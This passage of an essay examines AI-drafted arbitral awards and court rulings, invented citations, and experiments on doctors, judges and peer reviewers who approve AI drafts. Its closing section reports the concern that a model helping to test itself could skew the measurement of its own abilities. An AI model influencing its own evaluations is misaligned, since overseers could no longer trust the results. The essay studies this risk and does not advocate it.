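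ARIHQ and Osman first argued that the award conflicted with public policy. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected the argument because a legal error is not a ground for annulment. He added that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar clause, which required a contractor to give notice of a claim within 120 days. That case supported Jeanniot's conclusion, though he did not cite it.

Their second argument was that Jeanniot had delegated part of the decision to an AI tool, so the arbitration had not followed the agreed procedure. Sheehan accepted this argument, annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. The ground he used exists well beyond Quebec. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, compares it to a provision of the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts in most countries enforce foreign awards.

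### From law clerks to software

Sheehan's reasons for forbidding delegation all come from law about human arbitrators and judges. Parties choose an arbitrator for that person's experience and judgment. Arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, which Quebec's Court of Appeal had read as barring them from discussing a pending decision with outsiders. Sheehan also quoted that court's remark that judges often discover that a first impression is wrong only when they try to give reasons for it. Partasides and Lalive used the same argument against letting secretaries write awards.

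Sheehan concluded that the chosen arbitrator must personally draft the decision. Arbitrators may still use research assistants and clerks, and get help with translation or citations, as long as they remain responsible for the drafting. Read literally, his conclusion is stricter than Total Support, where the court accepted an assistant's first draft. He may only have meant that the arbitrator must stay in control of the text, which is roughly how Mayer Brown understands his comparison with law clerks.

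The judgment sometimes equates drafting with deciding. Sheehan cited guidelines from the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, as a clear ban on delegating the drafting of judgments to AI. But the passage he quoted forbids judges to delegate their power to decide, whether to an assistant or a computer program. A judge could obey that rule and still let an assistant or a program write a first draft.

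The health authority argued against a finding of delegation by citing Federal Court cases that had rejected complaints about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool used by Canadian immigration officers. Sheehan replied that the evidence in those cases showed an officer had made the decision. The health authority also argued that Sheehan needed an expert before he could find that Jeanniot had used AI or that the authorities were fake. Sheehan disagreed, because a fact in a civil case only has to be more likely than not, and the reference numbers plainly led to the wrong cases. Since all five authorities were invented, he found that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result.

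Sheehan stressed that courts should not annul every award that contains a wrong reference or that an arbitrator wrote with the help of AI. They should consider how serious the failing was and how it affected the award. He thought it had probably affected this one because a proper check might have led Jeanniot to change his mind. This is the weakest step in the judgment, since Sheehan had just cited a genuine decision that supported Jeanniot's conclusion. But another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently, so the result was not certain.

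### Reasons first, citations afterward

Jeanniot gave his account to *Global Arbitration Review*, a trade publication. Mayer Brown quote him as saying that he wrote the award himself, based on his own assessment of the facts and the contract, and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning." He admitted that he had not checked the authorities and said he had trusted the service in good faith. The judgment does not mention this account.

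If this is true, Jeanniot did not delegate the decision, because he had already assessed the dispute himself. A secretary who adds footnotes to a finished draft has not decided the case, even if the footnotes are bad.

But the tool seems to have added more than footnotes. The award quotes a sentence from the nonexistent article, which almost certainly came from the tool. It also describes what the nonexistent decisions held, for example that clauses like this one are enforceable if they are clear and reasonable. Someone who saw only the signed award could not tell whether Jeanniot already believed this and only wanted cases to support it, or asked for support and adopted whatever rule came back.

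Searching for authorities can also test a decision, much as writing out the reasons can. An arbitrator who looks for a supporting case and finds none has a reason to reconsider. A tool that invents a case when it can't find one removes that warning. Jeanniot could have restored it by looking up the five references, which takes minutes on a standard legal database.

By his own account, Jeanniot made the decision himself but skipped a check that might have changed it. That is a serious failure of care, but it is not the same as letting software decide. However, an arbitrator who had delegated everything would have reason to give the same account, and Jeanniot gave his to a journalist, not under oath.

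### What an invented citation proves

The Hague Court of Appeal refused to infer from Russia's linguistic evidence that the Yukos arbitrators had let their assistant decide. Habits of wording only help identify who wrote a text. Sheehan could infer more from Jeanniot's text because its invented citations were evidence about whether the signatory had checked it. Anyone who looked up the five authorities would have found that they did not exist, so if they are still in the signed award, the arbitrator almost certainly didn't look them up. The inference would be just as strong if a human secretary had invented them.

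In the Singapore cases, a copied typing error and a clause from the wrong contract were evidence of careless review. Invented citations are stronger evidence, because a careful reader can miss a typing error, but anyone who looks up an invented case will fail to find it.

The invented authorities gave Sheehan excellent grounds for finding that Jeanniot did not check the law he cited, but much weaker grounds for finding that someone or something else had decided the dispute. An award might contain five invented authorities because a tool wrote all of it, or because a tool added references to a finished draft. The authorities are about equally likely in either case, so they can't show which happened.

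A court could object to invented authorities without finding that the tribunal had delegated its decision-making. Mayer Brown suggests that an English court might consider it unfair to rely on them because the parties had no chance to comment. The losing party would still have to show that the tribunal might well have decided differently without them, and the genuine Court of Appeal decision would have made that harder for ARIHQ. American courts have even less room to intervene. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, doubts that one hallucinated citation would be enough for them to annul an award, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

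### LaPaglia v. Valve

The first American challenge came from John LaPaglia, who had claimed that he overpaid for computer games because Valve, which owns the online game store Steam, had broken competition law. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim together with those of 22 other people and ruled for Valve in January 2025. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia's lawyer, Morrow (2025), asked a federal court in California to annul the award on three grounds, and alleged in one of them that Saydah had outsourced his role to AI. Morrow had no invented case to rely on.

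The table lists Morrow's evidence for this, with other possible explanations.

| Evidence | Other explanations |
|---|---|
| Saydah issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, over the holidays, in a case with a 2,000-page transcript | Two pages a day is not especially fast, and he could have started during the ten-day hearing |
| He said he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos Islands | He had a reason to hurry, but could have hurried without AI |
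| He said he had used ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club | He knew how to use the tool, but an article for a club is very different from an award |
| The award contained facts nobody had put in evidence, including that the game platform Roblox had horror elements | He could have found these facts online or misremembered them |
| ChatGPT told a law clerk that the Roblox paragraph was probably AI-written because it was awkward and repetitive | People in a hurry also write awkward and repetitive paragraphs |

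The stray facts are the best evidence in the table. LaPaglia could have complained about them no matter who wrote the award, because an arbitrator shouldn't rely on facts that the parties had no chance to dispute. ChatGPT's assessment is the worst evidence because it has none of the safeguards of Russia's stylometric analysis, such as samples of Saydah's own writing or a test of how often the method is wrong.

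Saydah also never ruled on LaPaglia's separate claim that Valve had sold him a defective game. Morrow blamed this on the decision to hear 23 people's claims together. The omission is at least as good a sign of careless review as the Roblox paragraph.

Valve replied that there was no real evidence of AI use. It added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyers in the arbitration for filing a brief with citations that AI had invented. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* reports that the petition also attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that does not contain it. The quotation was about arbitrators who let other people examine the accounts in a dispute and adopted their conclusions without looking at the documents.

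The court dismissed the case in December 2025 because the amount at stake was too small for a federal court. It did not rule on whether Saydah had used AI, or on whether that use would have mattered.

### Judges, clerks and interns

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors in them. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion contained made-up quotations and wrong descriptions of earlier cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programs in schools. His order named parties and quoted witnesses who had no part in the case.

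In October, Senator Chuck Grassley published the two judges' explanations, written in reply to his questions. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the rulings had gone out before the usual checks.

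In Neals's chambers, the use of AI was hidden from the judge as well as the parties. A judge who thinks an intern has read the cases will probably look for an intern's mistakes, such as misunderstanding a decision, and may not check that a quotation exists. But according to the judges' explanations, both rulings went out without proper review, which would have been a failure even without AI. Wingate later introduced a second review of every draft and required staff to attach printed copies of the cases cited. These measures should stop invented cases, but they don't ensure that the judge has thought about the cases a draft relies on.

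When Mississippi's lawyers asked Wingate to explain the errors, he called them clerical. The litigants learned what had happened only because a senator later asked.

In South Africa, nobody has established whether a judge used AI in a similar case. The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) concerned a divorced father who wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge, who was filling in temporarily, ruled for the mother and ordered that the children stay at the school while the father appealed. The father's lawyers then found 11 discrepancies in the judgment on that order, and the mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate. (The published table of them has 12 rows.)

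Some entries were real cases with the wrong reference, and others were quotations that combined passages from different judgments. One case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", did not exist, although the acting judge had cited it in five paragraphs. He had also attributed some of the incorrect references to the mother's junior lawyer, who had supplied none of them.

In July 2026 all three appeal judges upheld the order, and two declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, wrote that AI was the most plausible explanation for the Lubbe citation. But she did not find that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to respond. She sent the matter to the body that disciplines lawyers. She wrote that if a machine had actually decided the case, she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to have a court decide it.

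Opperman's caution seems right. A person with muddled notes could have made many of the mistakes, though probably not the one about Lubbe. She also did not need to settle the question, because she was hearing an appeal and could apply the genuine law to the facts herself. She reached the same result as the acting judge. Sheehan, by contrast, could only annul the award or leave it in place.

The Supreme Court of India applied a much stricter rule in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), also from July. It held that a decision relying on fake material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the result (quoted by Opperman). A company law tribunal had relied on AI-invented precedents. According to TaxGuru, the bank told the court that its lawyers had never cited them, so they seem to have come from the tribunal's own research. An appeal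 tribunal had endorsed the ruling, including the precedents, and the Supreme Court set both rulings aside.

This rule is easy to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check every reference. But it treats one bad footnote as seriously as a judgment that no human considered. In the South African case, it would have undone a correct order and left the children's schooling uncertain until another judge could decide. It also does not apply to a judge who signs an AI draft without reading it, if the references are accurate.

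### An AI arbitrator that the parties agree to

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administered LaPaglia's arbitration, has offered an openly disclosed "AI Arbitrator" since November 2025. It is for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. From the descriptions by Bloomberg Government and Milo, a case goes roughly like this:

1. The parties agree to use the AI arbitrator.
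2. The AI analyzes their submissions and summarizes them.
3. The parties check the summary for accuracy.
4. The AI drafts a recommended award with legal reasoning.
5. A trained human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the final award.

The AAA expects this to take 30 to 45 days instead of the usual 60 to 75.

The parties know about the AI and have agreed to it, so they can't later complain that the arbitrator hid it. Their check of the summary is the most useful safeguard, because it happens before anyone decides and they know the case best. In the railway arbitration, DJO would presumably have noticed that the summary left out its argument about missing records. The arbitrator also gets a summary that both sides have already corrected, which few people who review a secretary's draft can count on.

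But this check doesn't cover the reasoning in the recommended award, so everything after step 3 depends on the human arbitrator, who reads a finished draft that includes a result, possibly before forming any view of the case. The descriptions don't show how closely arbitrators read the original documents or how often they change the outcome. The AAA could publish how often arbitrators change it. A low rate would be hard to interpret, since the drafts might be good, but a reasonably high one would show that arbitrators were not just approving them.

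Disclosure doesn't remove every legal risk either. French law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, as Mayer Brown point out, so a losing party could argue that the human had only signed what the AI decided. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that American courts might not enforce an award without a human "ultimately signing off". A signature alone would seem to meet that condition, even if the AI had decided the case.

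### Who has to be told

Guidance for arbitrators and judges consistently requires them to make the decision themselves and check what an AI tool produces, but it differs more on whom they should tell about using one. Under the AAA's guidance, arbitrators should disclose their use of AI tools to the parties. The arbitration lawyer Sarah Reynolds, in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, recommends disclosure when AI "materially" helps with drafting. Jeanniot might have thought that adding a few citations did not count as material help, so the AAA's broader rule would have been clearer.

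Judges generally have to disclose less. Under English guidance, they are personally responsible for everything issued in their name and should not enter confidential information into public AI systems, but they don't generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal nevertheless said publicly that he had asked ChatGPT to summarize an area of law for a judgment. Under interim guidance issued in July 2025, US federal judges and their staff should consider whether to disclose AI use, but they don't have to disclose it.

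The same difference exists between tribunal secretaries and law clerks, and it makes some sense because litigants can usually appeal. But an appeal court looks mainly for errors in the ruling. If the AI draft was competent, the court may have no reason to suspect that the judge never read it.

Many countries are still writing their rules. South Africa's judges agreed in 2026 to prepare an AI policy that separates administrative work from judging, and Opperman noted that the country had no guidelines of its own yet. India's Supreme Court published draft regulations in June, and *Beyond the Courtroom*, on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, considers them as a possible model for arbitration. In Australia, each court and tribunal makes its own rules, according to the Administrative Review Tribunal. California's Senate approved a bill in January 2026 to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to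 generative AI. Most arbitration rules already forbid this, and even under the new law a losing party would have to prove that the arbitrator had delegated the decision.

### When the citations are accurate

Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI if the award contained no hallucinations. Jeanniot's award failed because his tool invented cases and he did not look them up. An arbitrator who never reads the draft will leave no such evidence if he or she uses a better tool or runs the references through a citation checker. Better tools therefore make the law in an award more accurate but also make it harder to catch an arbitrator who didn't decide the case.

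Some evidence will remain in the text. Even if every case it cites is real, a draft can misstate a contract, rely on facts outside the record or leave out an argument. The parties know the file, so they can find these errors without knowing who or what made them. But human drafters make the same mistakes, and a court that finds one will usually leave the award in place. A style analysis might show that AI wrote the award, but it would have the same limit as the Yukos reports.

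AI help could, in principle, be much easier to reconstruct than a secretary's help. A conversation between an arbitrator and a secretary usually leaves no trace, but many AI tools save each request and response with its date. The record would show whether the arbitrator typed in a conclusion and three reasons before asking for a draft, or uploaded the file and asked who should win.

The losing party would still have to get the records. Milo reports that an American court ordered an expert witness to disclose the prompts used to pick documents out of a large collection. But expert witnesses have to explain their methods, while arbitrators can rely on the secrecy of deliberations. An English court would probably protect an arbitrator's requests to an AI tool as it protected the messages to the secretary in P v Q. An arbitrator could also delete the records or use a second tool without disclosing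 it.

Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used AI, partly for their own protection. A copy of the draft from just before they used the tool would be a good start. If Jeanniot kept such a copy, comparing it with the signed award would show whether the tool added only citations or also part of the reasoning.

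## Experiments on people who approve AI drafts

Courts rarely learn what an arbitrator did with a draft. Researchers can find out more about how people review drafts by planting errors in AI-written text, asking people to approve it, and counting the errors that get through. They have mostly tested doctors this way. Researchers have also tested whether an AI's wording changes its users' opinions, mostly among members of the public. They know much less about whether people who keep approving drafts lose skill.

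### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

More than 100 health systems use AI to help doctors answer the messages that patients send through online portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. To see how well doctors check such drafts, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area to review and edit 18 of them, addressed to invented patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

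- One misspelled the name of a drug.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines.
- One missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts containing four errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. The average doctor missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four, yet 90% of the doctors found the drafts trustworthy.

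At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but no more than 45% left the draft unedited. So for each faulty draft, at least one doctor in five edited the text and still sent the error. In the warehouse example, an edit history in which the arbitrators rewrote the analysis was strong evidence that they had checked the draft. Changes to tone or length would be much weaker evidence of checking.

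All 20 doctors worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how many would have made the same mistakes when writing from scratch. A doctor who had not kept up with vaccine guidance might have given the same outdated advice without a draft. The child's case is more worrying, because the draft left out the most important possibility and only five doctors noticed. The researchers suggested that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less watchful.

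Doctors seem more selective in their own clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the AI's drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. This suggests they weren't rubber-stamping the drafts, but it doesn't show that they caught the errors, since many of Biro's doctors also made edits.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

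Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

A randomized trial in Pakistan measured the effect of wrong advice directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors diagnosed six invented cases in 75 minutes, with ChatGPT recommendations they were free to ignore. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, and the rest received versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Doctors with the unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was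 14 percentage points. If all of it came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. Every participant had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

Radiologists did even worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, although they were approving a rating, not a text. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

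| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right but a lot when it was wrong. A reviewer's record on sound drafts, whether written by a tribunal secretary or an AI, is therefore a poor guide to how that person will handle a bad one.

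Pathologists did much better in a trial that compared their diagnoses with and without AI help. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. By the trial's strict definition of harm, adopting the model's error harmed the pathologist's diagnosis in only 12 of those 120. AI help improved diagnoses more often than it made them worse.

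The AI's error rate explains part of the contrast. It was about 2% for the pathologists and, after the first ten mammograms, 30% for the radiologists. An invented example shows why this makes average results hard to interpret. Suppose doctors writing alone get 50 of 1,000 replies wrong, while an AI gets 20 wrong. If doctors who review the AI's drafts miss two-thirds of its errors and add none, about 13 wrong replies go out. Patients are much better off, but mainly because the AI makes fewer errors than the doctors, since the review catches only about seven. If the AI were wrong as often as the drafts in Biro's exercise, the same review would let through about 148 wrong replies.

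An experiment can find that AI drafts improve decisions even if the people approving them are poor at catching errors. Trials with doctors generally report improvements or no clear effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes one by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnosis, and a second in which it improved treatment decisions but made doctors slower. In the second trial, doctors with GPT-4 did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone. If human approval doesn't make the result more accurate, it needs another justification, such as the need for someone to be accountable.

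Human review can work very well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably because clinicians know what a note they dictated should contain. Someone approving a reply that the AI composed has no such memory to check it against. Even in dictated or recorded notes, omissions may be particularly hard to spot, according to *For the record*.

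Evidence from real consultations also suggests that doctors don't simply copy what an AI gives them. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had assisted with a case, and did little better than chance. The doctors may have weighed the chatbot's assessments and reached their own conclusions, or they may have ignored the assessments. Ignoring them would protect the doctors from the chatbot's errors but wouldn't show that they could recognize one.

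### A trial with 1,559 judges

In the largest experiment with judges, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. They tested JudgeGPT, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of Pakistani cases and statutes. The first group got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

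After the trial began, the opinions of judges with access to JudgeGPT contained more text that a detection program classified as AI-generated. Courts with more specially trained judges resolved more cases. In a district where 20% of the judges had JudgeGPT and the training, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. The appeal rate changed by less than 1% and, if anything, fell.

That gain seems too large. If it came from the treated judges alone, each would have had to resolve nearly a third more cases, yet they logged in to JudgeGPT only about 1.5 times a week. Their colleagues may have benefited too, or something else may have changed in those districts. The estimate compares districts over time and has only one year of data after the rollout, so it is less reliable than the comparisons between individual judges.

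The appeal figures are also weak evidence that the judges checked the AI's work. They show how often the losing side challenged a ruling. The researchers could not yet measure how often higher courts reversed the rulings. In Louisiana, 13 years of appeals failed to reveal that judges were not reading prisoners' petitions.

The evidence on the opinions themselves is better. GPT compared opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the trial began, and picked the later one as better in about 59% of comparisons for the specially trained judges, against 42% for the judges without JudgeGPT. Two Pakistani lawyers who judged a sample without knowing which opinions were which agreed with GPT 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%). This suggests that GPT's choices were not just a bias toward another model's prose.

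None of this shows how often a judge would catch a wrong draft. The usage records suggest that the training led judges to ask the AI more often to improve or summarize text and less often to write whole passages. In many cases, then, judges were probably correcting the AI's version of something they had already written, which is easier than approving a complete judgment.

American studies differ on how often judges follow algorithms' bail recommendations. In one study that *Man and machine* (2026) summarizes, judges followed them 70% of the time, but in others, judges often overrode them. Overriding the algorithm doesn't always reflect good judgment. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently by making better use of information it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was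 not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

The public may not be able to tell good review from bad. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought an algorithm's decisions were less fair than a human's. Overall, the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the human barely scrutinized it. An institution that mainly wants its decisions to look fair therefore has little reason to pay for careful review.

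### Peer reviewers with and without AI

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, ran a similar test on peer reviewers for the International Conference on Machine Learning. One policy banned AI models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft the review. The researchers randomly chose a tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved them to the ban.

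The ban made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviews were about 7% longer where the rules allowed AI.

Many reviewers broke the rules, so the experiment would understate any effect of AI use. In a sample of reviews, a detection program classified 58.8% as human-written for papers moved to the ban and 37.0% for papers that stayed under the permissive rules. The ban therefore kept AI out of only about 22 reviews in every 100. Unless the detector was badly wrong, this is still enough to rule out a large average effect on scores in either direction. If AI involvement had raised a review's score by half a point, the two averages would have differed by about 0.11 points, but they differed by 0.01.

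It could still have raised some scores and lowered others. Also, neither of the two policies compared in the experiment allowed reviewers to sign AI-written reviews, so the results provide little evidence about people who do.

Kim and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment at a major machine learning conference, where researchers inserted a flaw into a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. People are often bad at finding errors, whoever wrote the text, so an experiment needs a comparison group working without an AI draft before it can attribute missed errors like the doctors' to the draft. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI advice. Correct advice made them more accurate than they were unaided, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate.

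### Whose opinion the text expresses

A draft can also change what its user believes. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. Their posts moved toward that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterward.

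A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. An AI assistant suggested biased completions as participants wrote about topics including the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Gmail and Google Docs have similar autocomplete features (PsyPost, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Participants' attitudes again moved toward the AI's position, and most did not realize that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them.

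Influence is compatible with independent judgment, but people who don't notice an influence can't easily weigh it against other evidence.

The effect was weaker when participants only read the same suggestions as text. An arbitrator reading a finished draft is closer to those participants, so these experiments may overstate how much a draft would change the arbitrator's mind. The experiments also concern political attitudes, which people can revise without checking anything, while an arbitrator has a contract and evidence to consult.

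Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, studied a different problem, in which people approve text that misrepresents them. They asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political proposals, list their reasons, and write a paragraph. An AI model then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons, or the participant's paragraph. Participants could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own.

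Other people then read both versions without knowing which was which. On 100-point scales, the approved AI paragraphs made their writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Most participants had said they did not want an AI to make their political views look more extreme. Yet about half of those who preferred the AI's version said it expressed their opinion better.

For a tribunal, the likely equivalent is an award that sounds more certain than the arbitrators were. They might agree on a €3 million deduction as the least bad estimate, then approve a draft that calls the method plainly correct. The result would be the same, but readers would think the question was easier than it was.

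### Effort and skill

Drafts save reviewers effort, which is largely their purpose. In Biro's study, 80% of the doctors said the AI drafts reduced their mental workload. It is harder to tell how much of the saved effort would have gone into useful checking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Lee and colleagues in which people with more confidence in AI put less effort into critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own abilities kept scrutinizing the AI's output. That is only a correlation, and trusting a reliable tool can be reasonable.

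Loss of skill is a separate question, because a reviewer who checks a draft lazily may still be able to write a good one. A 75-minute test can't measure it; researchers would have to let people work with AI for months, take it away, and compare them with people who never had it. Kim and colleagues cite some studies in which AI help reduced people's chances to develop expertise and others in which it supported learning.

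### Remedies that researchers have tested

Forming one's own view first, as the co-arbitrators in P v Q said they had done, should help, but it doesn't guarantee independent judgment. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. Nobody in this part of the experiment saw the AI's answer first, so the figure doesn't show how much recording their own answer first helped. Röttger's participants had all written a full paragraph of their own, and most still preferred the AI's.

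Whether the AI or the doctor gives an opinion first may matter less for average accuracy than one might expect. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources in either order. This doesn't show which order better protects doctors from the AI's errors.

Writing first also helps if the AI then works from what the person wrote. In Röttger's study, the AI distorted readers' impressions by an average of 10.5 points when it had only the person's numerical rating, 10.2 points when it had a list of reasons, and 4.8 points when it was told to rewrite the person's own paragraph. An arbitrator who gives an AI tool a conclusion and three bullet points may therefore get a draft almost as far from their own thinking as one based on the conclusion alone.

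The AI can also contribute after the human has finished writing. At another machine learning conference, ICLR 2025, researchers gave randomly chosen reviewers automated comments on reviews they had already written. Kim and colleagues report that 27% of these reviewers revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer and, in a blind evaluation, more informative. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes comments on how clear and useful a review was, so the reviewer still had to judge the paper.

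Hiding the AI's answer altogether can make people less accurate where the AI is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's two most likely answers to hard questions did 17.4 percentage points better than people with no help where the AI was right, and showed no clear gain where it was wrong. People who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers did not show this pattern. But where the AI was right, they scored 25.1 points below the people who saw its answers, and so apparently no better than people with no help.

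Labelling work as AI-written seems to change what people say they would do more than what they actually do. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked programmers what they would do if they could not verify part of a proposed code change but thought it was probably fine. 19.4% said they would block the change until they knew more if a person had written it, compared with 43.9% if an AI had. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, summarized in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), people received medical advice written by humans, some of it labelled as AI advice. Wrong advice made them less accurate whether or not it carried the AI label.

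General warnings have not worked well in several experiments. Röttger and colleagues repeated their experiment with 669 new participants and required some of them to acknowledge a notice, such as a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The notice had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it. In the follow-up to Jakesch's experiment, warnings about bias did not reduce the shift in attitudes, whether they came before or after the writing. This may be because a general warning gives people a reason for concern but doesn't identify which sentence to change.

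A draft that marks specific points as uncertain may work better. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on wrong answers when the AI uses a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depends on the wording. The AI also has to express doubt where it is likely to be wrong, and Röttger's results suggest that AI drafts tend to sound more confident than the people who approve them. Explanations are less promising. According to *AI Consilium*, a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not stop biased AI advice from making clinicians less accurate.

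Ghosh and colleagues tested whether reviewers do better if they answer questions before seeing a draft. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and then the text it produced. One group identified the plan's hidden assumptions, another said how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not add to participants' mental load. Combining the two exercises seemed no better and perhaps worse. Participants found the question about changing a step more helpful, so an institution that chose its safeguards by user preference could easily pick the wrong one.

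*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the evidence on time pressure and automation bias as inconsistent, and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. More review time would help only if reviewers used it to check the draft. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, so making each check quicker may help. JudgeGPT's designers did this by putting the source passages in footnotes that a judge could open and read.

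## What the legal record predicts for AI-drafted evaluations

AI developers already let their models do much of the testing of new models, and some scientists let AI write their peer reviews. The experiments on doctors and judges suggest how well people check this kind of work. The legal record also helps predict which mistakes will get through and how anyone will find out.

### Models that help to test themselves

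AI developers release each major model with a system card, a long report on what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. In its February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluation process "increasingly relies on our models." Its staff had used the model extensively, under time pressure, to fix the software that was testing it and to analyze the results.

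Anthropic admitted that a model with harmful goals could use this position to influence the measurement of its own abilities. It did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because the model's training was unlikely to produce such goals and Anthropic had found no sign of them. The second reason is partly circular, since the model may have influenced the tests that would have revealed such goals. Anthropic also warned that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand."

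A model that analyzes test results can affect the conclusion without writing any of the final text, much as a secretary can by summarizing the witness statements for an arbitrator. None of this means that Opus 4.6 wrote the system card.

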